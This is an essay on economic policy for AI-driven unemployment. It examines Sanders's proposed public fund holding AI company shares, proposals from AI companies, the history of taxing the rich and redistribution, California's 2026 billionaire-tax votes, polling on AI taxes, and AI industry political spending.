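A company can pay such a tax without spending any cash. If it has 100 million shares, it issues another 100 million to the fund, which halves each existing shareholder's stake. The LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, defends the legality of taxes in kind by citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. That precedent may not extend to company shares, and the companies would certainly sue.

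The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at June 2026 prices. Paying out 5% a year would give each resident just over $1,000, about the same as Alaska's latest dividend. To pay $15,000, the fund would have to be nearly fifteen times as large. Even 5% might be difficult at first, because several leading AI companies don't make a profit. The fund might have to sell shares each year to pay the dividend, which would gradually reduce the public's stake.

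Sanders says that if the AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. That is true of the government's budget, since the fund would not have borrowed to buy the shares. But the public would own half of the companies, so people who relied on the dividend would lose income. If Bruenig is right that competition from free models will keep AI profits low, a fund that held only AI shares would be a poor replacement for wages, and one that owned part of every company would be safer.

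A surprise tax on existing shares can't discourage investment that has already happened. But Newsday reports that any new AI company would owe the tax once its sales reached the threshold. The founders of a start-up that might be worth $10 billion would know that they and their investors could keep only $5 billion. Some would start a different kind of company, or start their AI company in another country. A lower rate on newer companies would reduce this problem but also slow the fund's growth.

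The bill would also give the public power, which could matter more than $1,000 a year. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, could use the fund's voting shares to block harmful decisions. But this would give political appointees half the votes in the AI industry, and a president who was eroding democracy would have an obvious reason to want control of the commission.

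### What the AI companies offer

In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included token taxes and public wealth funds with stakes in AI. Its June 2026 framework groups ideas by how high unemployment rises. At around 5%, Anthropic would expand the investment accounts the federal government has begun opening for newborns, eventually to all working-age adults, and let companies fund them with AI shares. At around 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and retraining. For unemployment above historical peaks, the framework lists basic income, wealth funds and new taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use. Anthropic says it isn't ready to recommend any of these, but that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share".

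The framework therefore gives the most detail on the situation that needs the least money. Its accounts would also take decades to build up meaningful sums, as Anthropic acknowledges. The government puts $1,000 into each newborn's account. If that grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 at age 18 and $24,000 at 65.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. Every citizen would have a stake, "including those not invested in financial markets" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The document describes its proposals as early and exploratory, and The Decoder points out that it doesn't say where the fund would get its money.

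In July, Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. OpenAI had been discussing a donation of 1% to 5% of the company with the White House for over a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. President Trump was interested in public stakes and had already taken them in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for taking them in AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*.

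At that valuation, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion. Paying out 5% of that stake each year would give every American about $6. If all the companies that Sanders's bill covers gave 5%, the yearly dividend would be about $100 per person. These offers could start a fund that later grew, but they would not replace anyone's wages. They could also make the public less willing to regulate or tax the companies, since voters would own small stakes in them.

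### Who could cut off the payments

People who can't return to work need to know that their income will continue. Designs for transfers and shared ownership differ in who could stop that income and what recipients could do about it.

| Design | Effect on spending | Who could stop or reduce it | Power it gives recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Fast and strong, then ends | State legislatures and Congress | Time to refuse a bad job |
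| Wage insurance | Moderate, for people back in work | Congress | Little |
| Universal basic income | Steady, and large if generous | Congress, in any budget | Votes, but nothing to withhold |
| Public wealth fund | Small until the fund is large | Whoever sets the dividend, or a market crash | Shareholder votes, through officials |
| Individual accounts | Small, unless people sell | A market crash or the owner's own bad decisions | Property that courts protect |
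| Voluntary gifts of company shares | Very small | The company, until it has handed them over | None until then |

Public ownership is harder to undo than a tax. A narrow majority in Congress can lower a tax rate, but Dynan and colleagues expect giving up shares to face larger political and legal obstacles. Companies also work hard to avoid tax so they can pay shareholders more, and a fund that owns shares benefits from this. But Alaska shows that a publicly owned fund doesn't guarantee residents a dividend. A constitutional rule fixing the payment as a share of the fund's value would protect people better than a promise.

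Individual accounts would give each person ownership of the asset, so a government would have to take people's property to empty 300 million accounts, whereas it could cut a dividend by changing its budget. But people might sell their assets. In 1992 Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Inflation was destroying their savings, and many sold the vouchers cheaply to buyers who then gained control of valuable businesses. Workers who had lost their pay would be under similar pressure to sell. Dynan and colleagues describe accounts whose holders could not sell or borrow against their claims on a public fund. These accounts would prevent such sales but leave the government in charge of the money.

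Investment accounts would have to be far larger than any now offered to provide a living. American households own roughly $60 trillion in company shares. Dividing all of it equally would give each person about $175,000, and 5% of that each year would be less than $9,000. If AI greatly increased profits, the same shares would pay much more, which is why supporters of shared ownership want people to own them before that happens.

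A basic income leaves ownership mostly as it is. People who spend their payments each month don't build up assets, so they depend on the next payment, and owners keep the wealth to lobby against it. In Wossnig's simulation, the Gini coefficient for wealth is about 0.63 without redistribution. An income tax that pays for a basic income hardly changes it, while taxes on wealth reduce it to about 0.15, though the exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions. In the same simulation, government debt grows out of control if a universal income is promised without enough tax to pay for it.

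### Countries where the profits go abroad

Most countries have no leading AI company whose shares they could take. Wossnig argues that the United States and Britain therefore need almost opposite policies. The United States can tax wealthy Americans who own AI, but a British wealth tax would miss owners who live in California. Taxable profits in Britain would also shrink as British firms paid more for foreign AI.

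Suppose a British company pays £100 to use an American AI model. The company deducts the £100 as a cost, so Britain collects no corporation tax on it, and the profit appears in the United States. A 20% withholding tax, which the British company would deduct from the payment and send to the tax office, would raise £20. A 2% tax on the AI company's British revenue, the rate Britain already charges on some digital services, would raise £2.

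If these payments were an eighth of output, as Wossnig assumes, they would come to £375 billion a year in an economy of Britain's present size. A 20% withholding tax would raise about £1,100 a year per resident, and a 2% revenue tax about £110. Even the larger sum, if the government could collect it, would replace only a small part of most people's pay.

Other governments could also interfere. Britain's tax treaty with the United States generally exempts royalties from withholding tax, so Britain might have to renegotiate the treaty before it could withhold tax on them. In 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A British family that relied on such a tax for its income would depend on politicians in Washington whom it couldn't vote out.

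In Growiec and colleagues' model, a country where foreigners own the AI is in the same position as one where the AI owns itself and keeps what it earns, because in both cases the income never reaches the population.

A country with no AI companies of its own can buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway's fund does. It then receives part of the profits, wherever the companies report them, without needing a treaty. But the market price already includes the profits that investors expect, and Britain would have to raise taxes or borrow to pay it. Poorer countries have less to invest and often have no way to get payments to their people. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection.

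## Do governments redistribute before a crisis forces them to?

A country can have enough money to support the unemployed and still adopt the necessary taxes too late. In theory, elections should prevent this, because a majority that is falling behind can vote to tax the rich long before anyone riots.

### What voters should want

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) turned this idea into a model. In the model, the government taxes all earnings at the same rate and divides the revenue equally among everyone. People who earn less than the average gain, unless the tax is so high that everyone works much less. A few very high incomes pull the average up, so the middle-income voter earns less than the average. That voter decides elections and wants more redistribution as the gap between their earnings and the average grows.

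Suppose average earnings would be $100,000 without the tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces everyone's earnings by 1% of their untaxed level. The middle voter would then choose these rates:

| Middle voter's earnings without the tax | Preferred tax rate | Payment to each person |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 17% | $13,900 |
| $50,000 | 33% | $22,200 |
| Nothing | 50% | $25,000 |

The last row describes a country where most voters have no work. These voters live entirely on the payment, so they choose the tax rate that raises the most money. But the model contains no capital. If machines did the work, the limit on taxation would depend on how easily owners could move or hide their assets, rather than on how much people were willing to work.

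The record often contradicts the median voter model. The top rate of US income tax was at least 70% from the New Deal until Ronald Reagan's presidency, according to The Nation's *The Latest Debate Over Taxing the Rich Misses One Crucial Fact*. It has been below 40% since the late 1980s, while inequality has risen. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* tested the model on US states from 1979 to 1991 and found little evidence for it. In *Inequality and the Size of Government*, Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) report that other studies often reject it too, and argue that the source of the inequality matters. Some governments did the opposite of what the model predicts. According to *Political Puzzle of Rising Inequality*, governments of both left and right made welfare less generous in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, although inequality was already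 rising.

### War and unequal sacrifice

*Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the opening chapter of Scheve and Stasavage's book *Taxing the Rich* (2016), compares top tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. Countries that gave everyone the vote early did not tax the rich more heavily as a result, and the evidence that high inequality led to higher taxes was very weak. Mass war had a much clearer effect. Scheve explains in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* (2016) that no country took more than 10% of high incomes before 1914. During the First World War the top rate rose from 7% to 77% in the United States, and from 2% to 50% in France by 1919, according to figures quoted by Michigan Radio.

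Scheve and Stasavage think fairness did more than the need for money to raise wartime taxes on the rich. The countries most desperate for money were not the ones that taxed the rich most. Governments conscripted workers but not capital, and owners profited from war orders while other people's sons fought. Even voters who normally wanted one tax rate for everyone could accept a higher rate for the rich as compensation. Britain's Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth". Once memories of the war faded, this argument became less persuasive and top rates fell, even though governments kept growing.

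The link between war and taxes is better supported than this explanation for it. The Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich*, a critical review of the book, accepts the link but finds little evidence that ideas about fairness caused it. Mass war also gave ordinary people more leverage as soldiers and munitions workers, and after 1917 rulers worried about the Russian Revolution. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* finds that, among countries at war, taxes on the rich rose much less where fighting had destroyed factories and other capital, because governments wanted owners to rebuild. A government trying to build data centres quickly might limit tax rises on the rich for a similar reason.

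Surveys give the fairness explanation some support. In *Equal Treatment and the Inelasticity of Tax Policy to Rising Inequality* (2022), Scheve and Stasavage report that many people in Germany, Britain and the United States believe that citizens, as equals, should all pay the same tax rate. Voters who believe this may oppose steep taxes on the rich however unequal the country becomes.

Advocates of taxing AI would therefore do best to show that the government had favoured the owners of AI companies. Ramzanali points out that these companies benefit from tax breaks and decades of publicly funded research. But Scheve and Stasavage observe that the most direct remedy for an unfair privilege is to remove it. Voters angry about tax breaks for data centres might be satisfied when the tax breaks ended, which would raise far too little to replace lost wages. Losing a job to software also looks less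 like a sacrifice imposed by the government than conscription did.

Scheve does not expect top rates to return to their post-war levels, because countries now fight with drones and professional soldiers.

### Must the rich lose their wealth violently?

In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, the historian Walter Scheidel (2017) attributes every major fall in inequality to one or more of four causes: wars of mass mobilisation, revolutions that transformed society, state collapse and plagues. Ordinary wars and failed uprisings usually had no such effect. Economic crises reduced inequality only briefly, and land reform worked best when it was backed by violence or the threat of it.

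The plagues reduced inequality by killing so many workers that the survivors could demand higher wages, while landlords' rents fell. AI would instead make labour less scarce, so market forces would tend to increase inequality.

Scheidel accepts that the fall in income inequality in Latin America in the early 2000s is the most promising peaceful counterexample, but calls it modest and possibly temporary. Sweden is a stronger counterexample because it fought in neither world war, yet the richest 1% of Swedes saw their share of all income fall from more than a fifth in the early twentieth century to about 4% by 1980. Scheidel would answer that the wars and the fear of communism also changed policy in countries that stayed out of the fighting. That is plausible, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, since almost everything governments did peacefully after 1914 happened in a world shaped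 by war or communism. Iacono (2018), in *Book Review*, hopes that other scholars will look harder for peaceful routes to equality.

Scheidel's theory also concerns large falls in inequality, whereas a government facing AI would first have to prevent a large rise. If it taxed AI profits and paid them out as fast as they grew, inequality would stay the same and the policy would not appear in Scheidel's history. Preventing a rise should be easier politically, because owners would give up part of a future gain instead of wealth they already had.

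### A slump and a pandemic

The New Deal was redistribution brought about by an election rather than by war or revolution, but it came late. US unemployment rose from about 3% in 1929 to about 25% in 1933, and Franklin Roosevelt took office more than three years after the stock market crash. His government then created millions of temporary jobs and, in 1935, set up unemployment insurance and public pensions. Strikes and the popularity of Senator Huey Long, who wanted to cap large fortunes, added to the pressure to redistribute.

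Taxes on the rich also rose in peacetime, which doesn't fit explanations that emphasize war. Herbert Hoover, Roosevelt's predecessor, raised the top rate of income tax from 25% to 63% in 1932 to reduce the deficit, and Roosevelt raised it to 79% in 1936. However, the 79% rate applied only to income above $5 million a year, which almost nobody had. The New Deal gave many people a lasting claim to government support, but the rich did not pay for all of it. Payroll taxes on ordinary wages paid for the new pensions, which at first excluded farm and domestic workers.

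In 2020 the US Congress redistributed money without a revolt forcing it to. It passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion within three weeks of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic, and no senator voted against it. Most adults received $1,200. Unemployment benefits rose by $600 a week, so most recipients got more than they had earned in their old jobs. Unemployment reached nearly 15% in April, yet poverty after taxes and benefits fell from 11.8% in 2019 to about 9% in 2020.

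Several features of the pandemic made this easier. Millions of people lost their jobs in the same few weeks, nobody could blame them for it, and politicians expected the emergency to end. The government borrowed the money instead of raising taxes on owners, many of whom gained when share prices recovered. When the extra payments stopped, the poverty rate rose again, to 12.4% in 2022.

AI job losses would probably spread over years, and politicians could disagree about their cause for much of that time. If the losses were permanent, a government could borrow to pay for the first few years of support, but not for decades. The pandemic is therefore good evidence that a government can get money to people quickly, but weak evidence that it would tax owners to keep the payments going.

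### California's vote on a billionaire tax

In November 2026, before any crisis of mass unemployment, California voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of people worth more than $1 billion. The healthcare workers' union behind it estimated it would raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare, with some for education. The union's main argument concerned federal cuts to health funding, and the money was not for people who had lost their jobs to AI. Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2% after billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it (Hwang, 2026, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*). Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one.

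Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and that California would lose income tax it relies on heavily. Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's largest teachers' union and other Democratic allies argued that a one-time tax would not solve a continuing budget problem.

The two arguments strengthen each other. If the state invested $100 billion at 5%, it would earn $5 billion a year, so it would lose money in the long run if departures cost it more than that in yearly income tax. People have no reason to leave over a tax they have already paid, but they might leave if they expected the state to charge it again. Moving to Texas is also much easier than escaping federal tax, since the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. The risk of departures is therefore a better argument against a state wealth tax than against a federal one.

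Voters also approved Proposition 42, which will make another attempt harder. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) explain in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that it bans new taxes on personal property such as business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. Billionaires gave the campaign $159 million, and its advertisements presented the measure as protection for pensions and retirement accounts. The measure led by only 2.6 points with about 96% of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). Lawmakers can't override the ban, so only another ballot measure could remove it. The union had already said it planned to try again in 2028.

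Californians rejected the billionaire tax but voted to extend a higher tax on incomes above $371,000 indefinitely to pay for education, as ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports. Voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners. Campaigns spent far less on the Washington and Colorado measures than on California's billionaire tax, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results came from campaign spending and how much from voters' preference for taxing income over assets.

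This preference would matter a great deal if AI enriched owners mainly through rising share prices. A founder whose shares gain $10 billion owes no income tax on the gain until selling them. California's extended tax would miss most of such a fortune, and Proposition 42 prevents the state from taxing the shares directly.

The vote can't show what people would do amid mass unemployment. Most Californian voters had jobs or pensions, and few expected money from Proposition 40. If half of them had lost their pay and the tax had promised them an income, a campaign about billionaires leaving might have persuaded fewer people. But the ban would still be in place if mass unemployment came, and voters would have to repeal it before they could tax anyone's wealth.

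### Polls on taxing AI

Polls suggest that taxes on AI companies are more popular than Proposition 40 was, though groups that want such policies paid for several of the polls. Ramzanali lists two of these, one for Project 270 in which 64% of voters in presidential swing states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies, and one for Working Families Power, a progressive group, in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to support workers. The polling firm Verasight also found 69% support for moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, as Senator Sanders proposes. Stanciuc (2026) cautions in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that the wording of such questions affects the answers.

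The Center for Shared AI Prosperity, an advocacy group, ran a more demanding test with the pollster Blue Rose Research, reported in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy, then had to choose a side. Of the 79 policies tested, 61 still had more supporters than opponents. Retraining and other job policies did clearly better than taxes, income support or shared ownership, so the policies that could replace wages on a large scale were among the less popular ones. A short counterargument in a survey is also a milder test of support than months of opposing advertising.

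### What the AI industry spent in 2026

AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. They were fighting over regulation rather than taxes. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

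The money bought less than the donors had hoped. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks spent $21.3 million for and against one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future opposed Bores, and he lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, but Democrats did well that year, so AI money may have had little to do with those losses.

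Some of the advertisements did not mention AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Such spending can earn a politician's gratitude even if it does not change anyone's mind about AI.

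These sums are also a poor guide to what owners would spend if a large tax came close to passing. Proposition 40's opponents spent about 38 cents for every $100 the tax was meant to raise. At that rate, owners facing Sanders's $7 trillion levy would spend about $26 billion, more than the total cost of the 2024 federal elections. They would probably need much less, because a campaign can buy only so many advertisements and Congress has only 535 voting members to lobby.

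Private money in politics does not explain every low tax on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage point out that Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden did so in 2004, although private money plays a much smaller part in politics in Sweden than in the United States. Even with strict limits on campaign spending, supporters of a tax on AI would have to convince voters that it was fair.
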